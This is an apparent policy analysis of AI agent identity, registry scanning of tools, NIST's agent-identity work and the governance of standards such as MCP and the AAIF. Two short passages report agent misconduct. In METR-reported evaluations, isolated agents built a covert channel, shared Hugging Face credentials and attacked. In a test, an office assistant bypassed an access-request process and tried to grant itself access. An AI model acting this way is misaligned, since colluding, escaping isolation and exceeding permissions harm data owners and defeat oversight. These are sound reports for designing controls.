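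Even the scanner with the 61% detection rate would raise mostly false alarms in a large registry, because it also flagged about 19% of the skills that reviewers considered acceptable. If 100 out of 10,000 skills were malicious and the scanner performed equally well on them, it would catch 61 and wrongly flag about 1,880 others, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. The reviewers' test covered more than whether a skill was malicious, so real rates could differ. But when so few skills are malicious, a scanner this inaccurate is better for choosing which skills a person should read than for deciding which to block.

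Reviewers can compete on quality only if users can compare their accuracy. Otherwise developers will prefer whichever reviewer approves the most tools. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) took a step towards comparison by publishing scanner results for 67,453 skills, but it withheld the human judgements that would show which results were correct.

Outside reviewers also need access to the tools and their history, which even an open registry can fail to provide. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's files became inaccessible and the registry stopped showing the text of users' comments. The scanners' accuracy figures therefore rest on a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly.

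Xiong and Zhang suggest that registries should show which version of a tool was reviewed, when, and whether a person or only a program reviewed it. NIST could recommend this without choosing a protocol or a reviewer. It could also advise reviewers to let approvals expire, so that abandoned tools drop off their lists. Reviewers would have to keep testing remote tools after approving them, because the operator of a remote tool can replace the program at any time.

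## Who should issue and check the identities of agents

Reviewing tools helps an agent's owner decide which tools to trust, but the owners of those tools must also decide which agents to trust. An agent's identity consists of credentials that show which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. Somebody has to issue these credentials, and anyone who checks them can turn agents away.

### One hotel booking and three agents

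Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for three nights in May and spend no more than €600. Her agent finds a room for €540 and asks a travel agency's booking agent to reserve it. The booking agent calls a payment company's agent, which charges the traveller's card.

| Step | Who needs identifying | What permission passes on | How it narrows | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
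| Traveller to her agent | The traveller and her agent | Book one room in Lisbon on those dates for up to €600 | The agent gets no other power over her accounts | The traveller |
| Her agent to the booking agent | Both agents, and the traveller as the guest | Reserve one particular room for €540 | The hotel is now fixed and the limit is €60 lower | The traveller or her agent |
| Booking agent to the payment agent | Both agents, and the traveller as the cardholder | Make one payment of €540 to that hotel | The booking agent can't pay anyone else or pay twice | The traveller, her agent or the booking agent |

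The payment company has the hardest decision, because it has never dealt with the traveller's agent. If it trusts the booking agent without checking, an attacker who hijacks that agent can charge any customer's card. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a program to use its legitimate permissions for the wrong party.

Withdrawing permission works only until the payment goes through, after which the traveller needs a refund. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, says that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules.

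Many people skip these steps and give the agent their passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the agency's August post on agent identity, describes this as a common pattern that leaves nobody clearly accountable. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax recommends that an agent doing a task for one person keep its own identity and attach that person's identity to each request. The agent can then do only what both it and the person have permission to do, and the logs show both names.

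An agent can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for access to data. When a tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant within seconds skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

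The article's remedy is to record the agent, the user's account, the item and one permitted action, and then accept a matching request only once. In the hotel example, if the connection fails and the booking agent tries again, the payment company returns the original receipt instead of charging the card again.

The traveller also has to give her approval herself. If her agent can click the "approve" button, the record doesn't prove that she agreed, so the article suggests a passkey tap or a face check for riskier requests. Dominic Forrest of iProov argues that with only a passkey, a company can't tell whether a person or an agent gave the approval. iProov sells face verification, so it benefits if companies agree with him, but the concern is reasonable where an agent controls the device.

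### Open enterprise standards

Large companies already have open standards for most of these steps. With OAuth, the traveller approves her agent's request on a login page. An authorisation server then issues an access token, a signed piece of data that lists what the agent may do and until when. OpenID Connect adds a second token that confirms who logged in.

SPIFFE identifies software by giving each running program a name and a short-lived cryptographic credential, after a tool such as SPIRE has checked the program and the machine it runs on. If the travel agency starts 50 copies of its booking agent, each copy can get its own credential, which expires soon after the copy stops. Expiry helps because companies tend to forget old credentials. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists the "orphaned" identities of retired agents among the risks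 identified by the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group.

An extension called OAuth Token Exchange handles delegation. The booking agent presents the token it received and its own credential, and gets a new token that names both the traveller and the booking agent. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the agent request permission for one payment of €540 to one hotel instead of general permission to make payments.

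The booking agent could forward the original token, but Thakker warns that an attacker could then steal it at any step. Ordinary access tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A further extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a secret key that the agent holds, so a copy is useless without the key.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations, showing how much damage agents can do with credentials that are not tied to keys. According to the Kantara article, the research organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up a channel between them, and about 700 took part in the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. Tying the credentials to keys would have made sharing harder, though an agent that breaks into the machine holding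 the key can still use it there.

These standards work less well for long chains of agents, where a withdrawn permission can stay usable for longer. Suppose every token lasts five minutes and the companies' servers don't share revocations. The traveller withdraws permission just after her agent receives a token. Her agent presents it to the travel agency just before it expires, and the booking agent exchanges it for a new one. Just before that token expires, the payment agent exchanges it for a third. The permission lasts about 15 minutes after she withdrew it, and with *n* tokens of *L* minutes each it could last about *n* × *L* minutes. If the servers refuse to issue any token that outlasts the one it came from, the limit is five minutes.

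A token can also list the earlier agents in the chain, but under the Token Exchange standard that list is for information only. The payment company must base its decision on the traveller and the agent now calling it, so it can't refuse a payment because it distrusts an earlier agent, such as the traveller's own. The software company WorkOS tells developers whose systems depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer".

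The bigger difficulty is trust between companies. Inside one company, an administrator tells every service which authorisation server to accept. The traveller's agent and the travel agency have no common administrator, so the agency has no reason to accept a token from a server it doesn't know. NIST's August post cites newer work on this problem, including WIMSE, a project on identifying software across different systems, and transaction tokens, which are meant to reduce permissions as they pass along a chain. These can standardise the messages, but the agency still has to decide which senders to trust.

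### Accounts from one platform

A platform can avoid this difficulty by giving all three agents accounts on its own system. Suppose the traveller's phone maker runs such a system. The travel agency and the payment company register their agents, and the phone maker checks that both companies are real. When the booking agent asks for €540, the phone maker compares the request with the traveller's original instruction, which it stored itself. The traveller can stop all three agents with one switch, and the phone maker can suspend a dishonest agency for every customer at once.

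The arrangement fails when a company has no account. An agency with a cheaper room may not have joined, or the phone maker may have rejected it to protect its own booking service. An agency that loses its account loses all its customers on the platform. The phone maker also learns where the traveller is going and what she pays, even though it provides neither the room nor the payment.

A single issuer is also an attractive target. In 2023 attackers who had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys forged login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency. Microsoft's tokens used an open format, but this didn't help because one company's key gave access to so many accounts.

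### Public registries without an owner

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised decentralised identifiers in 2022. To make one, the travel agency creates a pair of keys for its booking agent, keeps the private key and publishes the public key under a name. Anyone can look up the name, get the public key and check that a message came from whoever holds the private one. Some types of identifier store the public key on a blockchain, and others store it on an ordinary website.

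The name alone gives no reason to trust the agency. The agency also needs a verifiable credential, which is a statement signed by someone else, such as a regulator's confirmation that it has a licence to sell travel. Indicio, which sells this technology, argues that agents need a cryptographic link to a legitimate person or organisation, authorisation for the particular action, and the consent of the person they act for, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents change the identity security question*. Verifiable credentials can contain all of this information, but the payment company must still choose which issuers to trust. A few respected issuers could therefore have much the same power as a platform's owner, even though nobody owns the names.

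ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard that Consensys recommended to NIST, is meant to reduce the need for such issuers by publishing each agent's record. Its identity registry links each agent to a description of what it does and how to reach it. A reputation registry holds feedback from customers, and a validation registry holds the results of others' checks on the agent's work. The traveller's agent could read feedback on the booking agent before hiring it.

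The draft acknowledges that one person can register many fake agents and have them praise one another. If registering a fake customer and posting a review cost 20 cents, five hundred excellent reviews would cost $100, much less than a thief could make from one €540 booking. The payment company could count only feedback from reviewers it already trusts, but then somebody has to choose the reviewers. An agent's entry is also a token that its owner can sell, so a fraudster could buy an agent with years of honest feedback.

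These registries identify the booking agent but don't show that the traveller approved anything. She would need a separate delegation for that, such as a spending limit in her wallet. If she loses her key and hasn't already arranged a way to recover it, she may be unable to withdraw that delegation, because there is no company to call.

| | Open enterprise standards | Accounts from one platform | Public registries |
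|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues an agent's identity? | The company that runs the agent | The platform's owner | The agent's owner, by creating keys and registering a name |
| How does the payment company check the traveller's permission? | It verifies a token naming her and the booking agent | It asks the platform | It verifies a delegation that she signed |
| Who can withdraw the permission? | The traveller, through the server that issued the token | The traveller or the platform's owner | The traveller, if she still has her key |
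| When does it fail? | When the companies have no agreement about whose tokens to accept | When a company has no account | When a company can't tell honest newcomers from fakes |

Companies can also combine these approaches. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service that ties each agent to a domain, according to the Technology Policy Institute. The web already has a similar system. Since 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt has automatically issued free certificates to anyone who controls a domain, so a small shop can prove that a website is its own without a large company's approval. Fraudsters can get these certificates too, because a certificate confirms only that a browser has reached the site at a given name. Users or their software must still decide whether to trust the site's owner.

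### NIST's concept paper

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, wrote the February concept paper. NIST named six standards that a demonstration might use. Four were MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE with SPIRE. The fifth, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems, so a company can close all of an agent's accounts when it retires the agent. The sixth, Next Generation Access Control, uses the attributes of users and data to decide who may see what, and can change the rules when circumstances change. For example, it could stop an agent from reading customers' passport details once the agent gains a tool that posts to public websites.

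All six are open standards, so the paper favoured published specifications from the start. But it covered only agents inside enterprises, where an organisation can control both the agents and the systems they reach. Its examples were agents that help staff with everyday work, analyse security data, or develop and deploy software. The first phase would not address "external agents from untrusted sources", and the paper left public-facing agents and individuals' agents for possible later phases.

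This scope leaves out most of the hotel booking. The travel agency could use NIST's six standards to manage its own booking agent, but the project would not have covered how to deal with a traveller's unknown agent. The paper didn't list decentralised identifiers, public registries or signatures for agents that visit websites, although it invited suggestions. Starting with enterprises was sensible, since a company can enforce rules on its own agents and measure the results. However, the debate over open standards and closed platforms is mainly about dealings between strangers, on which the paper offered little.

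### What respondents wanted

Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told a conference covered by Biometric Update that the NCCoE had received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He said respondents disagreed about whether standards should change gradually or radically, with more favouring gradual change.

SpruceID, which builds open-source identity software, argued in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that an agent needs both an identity and a set of capabilities suited to the environment where it runs. It also objected to the friction of OAuth's approval steps. In a shorter account of its comments, SpruceID favoured signed authorisation policies that can move between systems. The traveller could sign her €600 rule once, and each company could check it without asking her again. But if she later cancelled the rule, copies of it would keep working at any company that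 didn't check for cancellations.

Besides decentralised identifiers, astral100 recommended the AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, as a working example of agent identity on an open network. The example is useful partly because it shows how hard full decentralisation is. Most accounts use identifiers from a directory that Bluesky set up, so their owners hold the keys but still depend on a shared service to look up names.

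The OpenID Foundation submitted comments to CAISI's separate inquiry. Its threat-modelling group was concerned about a mismatch between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed. The foundation described the infrastructure as "still maturing in its use and deployment", which suggests that companies need to do more than switch on existing standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute, commenters also agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

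### The August and October posts

NIST drew on these responses in its August post. Besides shared passwords, it criticised long-lived keys, overly broad permissions and agents that run under a person's own account on a local computer. It also identified a risk in an MCP feature called elicitation, which lets the software ask the user for more information partway through a task. An agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

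NIST conceded in August that consumers' agents are a greater challenge, because a company has little control over their identity and may not be able to tell an agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance was looking at ways to issue agents credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work was at an early stage. NIST expected people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method was also easy. For example, a traveller who has to configure an authorisation server before booking a hotel will probably type in her password instead.

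The ten design tenets that Booth and three co-authors published on 27 October apply to both enterprise and consumer agents. Biometric Update summarises what they require:

- An agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
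- A record of its actions shows any tampering, and the agent cannot alter it.

These requirements depend on one another. To stop a confused deputy, for example, NIST wants to combine delegation and minimal access with separate policies and with access decisions that follow fixed rules. In the hotel case, the payment company's software would compare the request with the traveller's approval, and nothing the booking agent's model wrote could change the €540 limit.

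The tenets don't settle who should issue identities. A platform can easily trace an agent to the person who launched it, because it issued both accounts. A company using OAuth and SPIFFE can also trace its own agents this way. An ERC-8004 entry may lead only to an anonymous key, so its owner would need an additional credential to meet the tenet. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten tenets.

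The demonstration does not appear to have begun. In mid-November 2026, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments" and described a "potential" project. By then, the NCCoE had published a summary of the responses and started taking comments on a rolling basis. It plans both enterprise and consumer demonstrations. The consumer demonstration will be more informative for this dispute because NIST will have to show how a company should treat an agent it didn't issue an account to.

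### Checkpoints on the web

Many agents visit ordinary websites instead of using MCP or a payment interface. Sites traditionally recognise automated visitors by the name in their requests, which anyone can fake, or by their network address, which may change. Puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human no longer work well either. Biometric Update reports that an OpenAI employee shared a video of GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of a game based on such puzzles.

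Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, promotes cryptographic signatures as the replacement. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain and signs each request with the matching private key. The hotel's website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature. In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced a category of "signed agents" that initially included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent.

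Signatures help honest agents. A criminal can't impersonate a well-known agent without stealing its key, so the hotel can admit that agent and still block impostors. If one operator's agents send too many requests, the hotel can slow them down without blocking everyone on the same network. But the signature doesn't show that the traveller approved the booking, so the hotel still needs something like an OAuth token.

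Anthropic warned NIST in its March letter that intermediaries could use identification to block agents or charge them. Cloudflare's products show that this is possible. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for AI companies) by default on new customers' sites, and started testing a service that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. An agent booking a room for a customer differs from a crawler, but an intermediary that can recognise both can apply the same controls to both.

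Charging agents for visits would favor large companies. OpenAI or Google could negotiate with Cloudflare and pay for millions of visits, but a student who has written a better AI travel agent probably could not. A hotel that wants the student's customers might lose them because it never changed Cloudflare's default setting. Anthropic has a financial interest in this question because its agents would have to pay, and Cloudflare has one because it would sell the service that checks them.

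Websites also have a fair case for charging. An agent uses their servers and skips their advertisements, and some sites can't afford this if agents replace most of their human visitors. Refusing to identify agents wouldn't keep the web open either, because a site that can't tell a useful agent from a malicious one may block both, or admit only the few companies whose network addresses it already knows. Perplexity hid its shopping agent from Amazon to avoid being blocked, and Amazon sued.

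The risk to competition comes mostly from having the same company verify agents' signatures and decide which verified agents to admit. Any website can verify a signature mechanically using a published method, whereas admission is a commercial choice. If Cloudflare does both for millions of sites, it can influence which agents succeed. NIST could recommend signatures and also advise intermediaries to publish their admission criteria, leave the final choice to each site and offer appeals to rejected operators. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* quotes US National Security Agency advice that developers keep a trusted registry of agents and deny access to any outside it. That is sound for one company's internal systems, but on the public web it would give whoever kept the registry control over every newcomer.

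The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core protocols, set up a working group on authenticating bots in 2025. The agents' signatures use a standard that the IETF finished in 2024. The group is working on how a website finds the right key and what an agent's signature has to include. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google wrote the main early draft, and Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare began supporting the method while it was still a draft.

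Work on tracing whom an agent acts for is at an earlier stage. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed it, and a "birds of a feather" session called AUDIT dealt with tracing delegation between agents. The IETF uses such sessions to explore whether a subject needs its own working group.

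Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what this means for the people they act for. The effect on those people's privacy depends on how many of them share an agent's key. Millions of people use ChatGPT's agent, so its signature reveals little about any one of them. If the traveller runs an open-source agent on her own computer and signs with her own key, every hotel, clinic and newspaper site it visits sees the same key. Those sites could compare records and follow her across the web more reliably than with advertising cookies, which she can delete.

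Anonymous tokens could reduce this problem. An issuer checks the traveller's agent once and gives it a batch of tokens that websites can verify but can't link to her or to one another. The hotel would learn that the agent had passed the check and had not used up its allowance of visits. The IETF has already standardised such tokens for human visitors as Privacy Pass. But websites would still have to agree on which issuers to accept, and each issuer would decide which agents qualify.

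## Who writes the standard and who gains from it

When NIST builds its demonstrations of agent identity, it will have to choose particular standards, which will give a head start to companies whose products already follow them. Consensys expects large platforms to gain the most, and argues that the infrastructure for trusting agents "should be shared, not captured". Capture happens when the companies that a rule affects shape it to suit themselves. This can happen openly, because a large company can send ten engineers to a standards committee for three years, while a small one may be unable to spare anyone for a week.

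### How firms could capture voluntary guidance

In the Technology Policy Institute's June 2026 analysis of the filings, Scott Wallsten and Sarah Oh Lam point out that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, and that a standard written around one design helps the firms that already sell it.

Suppose buyers begin to demand a yearly outside test of every agent, and the test costs $200,000. A start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on the test, while a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.001 per cent. The large company would gain an advantage even if nobody at NIST or on its own staff had intended it.

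Wallsten and Oh Lam nevertheless thought capture was not yet a major problem, because the filings came from so many layers of the market, from AI models to monitoring tools.

That is only modest reassurance. A list of who wrote to NIST doesn't show how much of each market they hold. Some companies also work at several layers, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon do with models, cloud services and agent tools. Firms that don't compete can still want the same rule. For example, a cloud platform and a monitoring company would both profit if NIST recommended that every agent keep years of detailed logs.

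The two analysts worried more that NIST's choice of an identity design would give the design's developer a lasting advantage. They saw the same danger in certification schemes and in any required enforcement layer outside the model. An open standard would limit that advantage, and all six standards in NIST's concept paper on identity were open.

In the Institute's view, voluntary guidance would still have these effects, because it would reach companies through lawsuits, government purchasing and insurance. Suppose a five-person company sells an agent that answers email for dentists, and the agent sends one patient's records to another. The patient sues for negligence, and her lawyer points out that NIST had recommended a check that the company left out. A US court doesn't have to treat a voluntary standard as the measure of reasonable care, but a jury may find it persuasive. Meanwhile, a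 military clinic will buy the agent only if the company follows the guidance, and the company's insurer asks whether it does before setting a premium.

Purchasing rules affect only companies that sell to government or supply those that do, and insurance affects companies that need cover. The risk of a lawsuit affects more companies, though it may seem remote to a developer until something goes wrong. The Institute cites no cases or contracts to show how strong each pressure is. The Institute's main claim about voluntary standards is still believable, because private companies followed NIST's old advice on changing passwords for years without being required to.

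### Who spoke up for small developers

According to the Technology Policy Institute, only one filer, ACT (The App Association), directly raised the effect on competition. Guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind might, for example, call for people to monitor an agent around the clock, which a two-person team making a recipe app could not do.

In its filing, Consensys predicted rules that only large, vertically integrated platforms could satisfy. TechNet expected "pay to play" identity schemes to reduce competition and increase lock-in, and argued that steering buyers towards a few suppliers would also concentrate security risk. It wanted federal agencies to buy from a wider range of vendors, and cited warnings about relying too much on one vendor from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents.

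Anthropic raised a related worry that a few gatekeepers might come to control agents' tools or their access to websites. It focused more on competition among AI companies than on what compliance would cost a small developer.

The Institute therefore understates how many filers shared ACT's concern, though these filers would need different remedies. NIST could help ACT's members by matching its requirements to an agent's risk and describing cheap ways to meet them. It could address TechNet's concern by recommending credentials that anyone can get without a large fee. Consensys wanted open-source and decentralised communities to help write the guidance, but this wouldn't help a small developer much if the resulting test still cost $200,000.

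### MCP's path from a company to a foundation

Large firms can also dominate the bodies that write open standards, so Consensys's remedy doesn't remove the risk of capture. MCP is the most important current case. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and controlled its early development. In July 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced formal governance. Anyone may submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal, a written case for changing the protocol, and a maintainer must then sponsor it.

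On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and Anthropic donated MCP to it. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block donated goose, an open-source agent. The AAIF's eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

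Companies pay to join the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and those that pay more get more say in running it. The dues in the table come from AAIF's *Members* page and apply to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Role in running AAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat for each of eight members, with no places left |
| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for a shared representative on the board |
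| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | Participation in working groups and the right to nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Participation in community work, but no vote |

A start-up with fewer than 100 employees that doesn't yet belong to the Linux Foundation pays $10,000 in total. Many companies can afford that, but it gives them little power. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, described a Technical Committee made up only of one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to add them. It meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch. Gold members had one representative on the board, Zhong Wu of Shopify. Nalley, who chairs the board, works for AWS.

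The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members by October. Its broad membership makes it more useful as a meeting place but doesn't change who holds the seats. The eight Platinum companies also come from several layers of the market, including models, cloud computing and web security. The Technology Policy Institute saw the variety of layers as a protection against capture, but in the foundation, large firms from those layers make decisions together.

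### Who controls the specification

Even a Platinum membership doesn't include a vote on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. Under MCP's governance rules, technical seats belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved place. One purpose of this rule, according to an earlier MCP governance proposal, was to "prevent capture by any single organization". Individuals can therefore propose changes without paying.

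Two Lead Maintainers, both of whom work for Anthropic, have final authority. They can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, announced in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post in April that Den Delimarsky was joining him as Lead Maintainer. The six other Core Maintainers include Clare Liguori of AWS, Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Paul Carleton of Anthropic.

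The donation gave MCP a neutral legal home but left Anthropic employees with final authority over the protocol. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve the change. The other six Core Maintainers therefore cannot abolish the Lead Maintainers' veto unless a Lead Maintainer proposes the change.

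Seats belong to individuals and have no term limits, so maintainers keep them when they change jobs, and a company can gain influence by hiring a maintainer. A rule against reserved seats doesn't limit how many maintainers work for the same employer.

MCP's licence is the main check on Anthropic. The specification and code are available under the Apache License 2.0, so anyone can copy them and develop a rival version under another name. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could credibly threaten to do this because their products have enough users to get a new version adopted. A small developer has the same legal right, but few others would adopt its version.

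So far, Anthropic's rivals have been willing to help improve MCP. In January 2026 the project launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show charts, forms and other interactive displays inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, drawing on OpenAI's software and a community project. Nalley credits the move to neutral governance for this cooperation. But the two companies had published their proposal in November 2025, before AAIF existed, so the foundation can't be the whole explanation.

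### Whether a foundation is faster

Anthropic relied on MCP to argue that bodies like AAIF work quickly. It told NIST that it had donated the protocol less than a year after releasing it, and that no formal process could have matched this pace. The gap was about two weeks more than a year, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

The bigger problem is that MCP spread through the industry while Anthropic still controlled it. Its rapid adoption is good evidence that one company can quickly establish a useful design by publishing it under an open licence, but much weaker evidence about how fast a foundation can settle a dispute among hundreds of members.

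Formal bodies are slower. ISO typically takes about three years to produce a standard, and spends some of that time finding mistakes before people depend on the design. Anthropic made its standard available sooner by leaving part of that work to users, but server owners then had to keep up with repeated changes to the standard's login rules.

### AAIF against the federal criteria

Federal policy prefers standards from voluntary consensus bodies, which must satisfy the five criteria in Circular A-119. The table compares MCP's arrangements with those of ISO and the IETF.

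| Criterion | ISO | IETF | MCP and AAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | People take part through national standards bodies | Anyone may join a working group's mailing list for free | Anyone may propose a change to MCP, but most of AAIF's votes belong to companies that pay the highest dues |
| Balance | Each national body has one vote and is supposed to consult a range of interests | There are no quotas, and people take part as individuals | Eight companies hold most of AAIF's board, and two Anthropic employees can veto changes to MCP |
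| Due process | Drafts pass through fixed stages, including a 12-week ballot | Drafts and discussions are public, with a final call for comments | Proposals are public and maintainers must record decisions, but the project may also use private channels |
| Appeals | National bodies can appeal to ISO's management | Participants can appeal to senior groups outside the working group | MCP's governance rules offer no appeal beyond the Lead Maintainers |
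| Consensus | At least two-thirds of participating members must approve a draft, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Working-group chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" | Core Maintainers vote, and a Lead Maintainer can overrule them |

MCP does best on openness. A developer can contribute without joining AAIF, paying dues or finding a national body to represent her. She still needs a sponsor, and the maintainers expect people they promote to agree with the project's direction, so someone who wants a very different protocol may have little influence.

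The record on due process is mixed. Lead Maintainers are supposed to explain their reasoning in public, which helps outsiders challenge it. But the minimum comment period for changing the governance rules is five days, so a volunteer on holiday could miss the whole discussion.

The Agentic AI Foundation fails most clearly on balance. In May it announced that Consumer Reports, the US Army and Sandia National Laboratories had joined as Associates (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and NIST joined in October. These members bring consumer and government views into the foundation but cannot vote. NIST thus has roughly the observer's role that Anthropic had recommended for government.

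MCP also falls short on appeals and consensus. The project's rules provide no impartial panel to hear a complaint from a developer who believes the leads rejected her proposal in order to protect Anthropic's products. If one person can overrule a majority, a decision may not reflect general agreement, even if the maintainers usually reach it.

On this evidence, MCP probably doesn't qualify for the legal preference that consensus standards receive. Federal agencies can still use it, and NIST can still recommend it as an example. The maintainers could also submit MCP to a formal standards body once it stops changing so often, which would combine quick early development with a broader review later. The Linux Foundation's SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, followed this route and became an ISO standard in 2021 after years of use.

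### GOSIP and TCP/IP

NIST has already tried and failed to make federal agencies adopt an open standard from a formal standards body. In the 1970s and 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often couldn't exchange data. In 1978, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols in seven layers, from the physical wiring up to applications such as email.

Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP with US military funding. IP moves packets of data between networks, and TCP puts them in order and has the sender resend any that go missing. The military's research network, ARPANET, adopted TCP/IP in 1983, and the National Science Foundation chose it for its academic network in 1985.

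Anyone could implement either OSI or TCP/IP, but ISO charged for its documents, whereas the TCP/IP specifications were free. Many governments expected OSI to win because an international body and major computer companies supported it. In 1988 the US government published the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a federal standard from NIST that listed the OSI protocols agencies should buy. The standard became mandatory for many new network purchases in August 1990.

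The mandate controlled what agencies bought but not what they used. Agencies could buy TCP/IP products alongside OSI ones, and some bought the required OSI software but kept using TCP/IP. Others obtained waivers. In 1994 an expert panel advised the government to accept both protocol families, and in May 1995 NIST dropped the OSI requirement.

TCP/IP had a large advantage by then. The University of California, Berkeley, had included a working version in its Unix since 1983, so many universities already had the code. Engineers could connect their machines, find faults and share corrections. Many OSI products arrived later and cost more. An agency that installed only OSI couldn't reach most of the people already on the internet, and every new TCP/IP user made this drawback worse.

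The way ISO developed OSI may also have hurt it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) discusses the historian Andrew Russell's argument that openness was OSI's "noblest aim, and fatal flaw". Because so many parties could take part, some could delay or disrupt the work, and the committees couldn't resolve every conflict. Russell also considers the internet's engineers less democratic than the formal bodies, since they preferred to spread a workable design quickly. ISO therefore came closer to meeting today's federal criteria, although OSI was less successful than the internet's standards.

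Faveri and colleagues credit government adoption and procurement with helping TCP/IP win. They are right about the military and the National Science Foundation, which paid for networks that people used, but GOSIP pushed federal purchasing away from TCP/IP for almost five years. Government money seems to have helped more when it supported a working system than when NIST tried to choose the winner in advance.

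This history is a reason to test agent protocols before recommending them. The IETF has long asked for at least two independent implementations that work together before it gives a protocol its highest status. NIST could apply a similar test in its identity demonstrations by having agents from two separate teams complete a hotel booking together.

A preference for working code favours whoever releases a product first. In the market for agent tools, that gives MCP an advantage over anything a formal committee might design. The same preference can also delay work on security. The early internet's main protocols sent passwords and messages without encryption, and engineers have spent decades adding protections.

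The internet's engineers also had to decide who would control their successful design. In 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a small senior group, proposed basing the next version of IP on part of OSI. Members of the wider IETF community objected strongly, and the board lost its authority to approve standards. David Clark of MIT said that year that the community believed in "rough consensus and running code". MCP's Core Maintainers have no comparable way to take power from the leads, unless they leave and develop a rival version.

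### From SSL to TLS

The encryption that protects web traffic also began as one company's product. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) so customers could send credit card numbers to online shops. In version 2.0, released in 1995, an attacker who could interfere with a connection could make the browser and shop use weaker encryption than both supported. Netscape replaced the design with version 3.0 the following year.

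Microsoft had meanwhile developed a competing protocol. If each company had kept its own, online shops might have needed to support both to serve everyone. In 1996 the IETF set up a working group to produce a common standard, which it published in January 1999 as Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.0. TLS 1.0 was very close to SSL 3.0 but not compatible with it. Tim Dierks, an editor of the standard, later recalled that the group changed the name and some details partly so that the IETF wouldn't seem to be approving Netscape's protocol unchanged.

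Netscape gained less from this success than one might expect. Its browser lost most of its users to Microsoft's, and AOL bought the company in 1999. Others continued to develop TLS. Writing the first version of a standard can give a company a head start but doesn't guarantee lasting control if competitors can implement the standard and someone else decides what goes into the next version.

Shared control also made it possible to abandon the original design. The IETF told developers to stop using SSL 2.0 in 2011 and SSL 3.0 in 2015, after researchers found serious weaknesses. A company with many customers on an old version might have been more reluctant to do so. Academic researchers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 and reported flaws before the IETF published the final standard in 2018. The work took more than four years, but it gave reviewers time that they did not have before Netscape released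 SSL to its first users.

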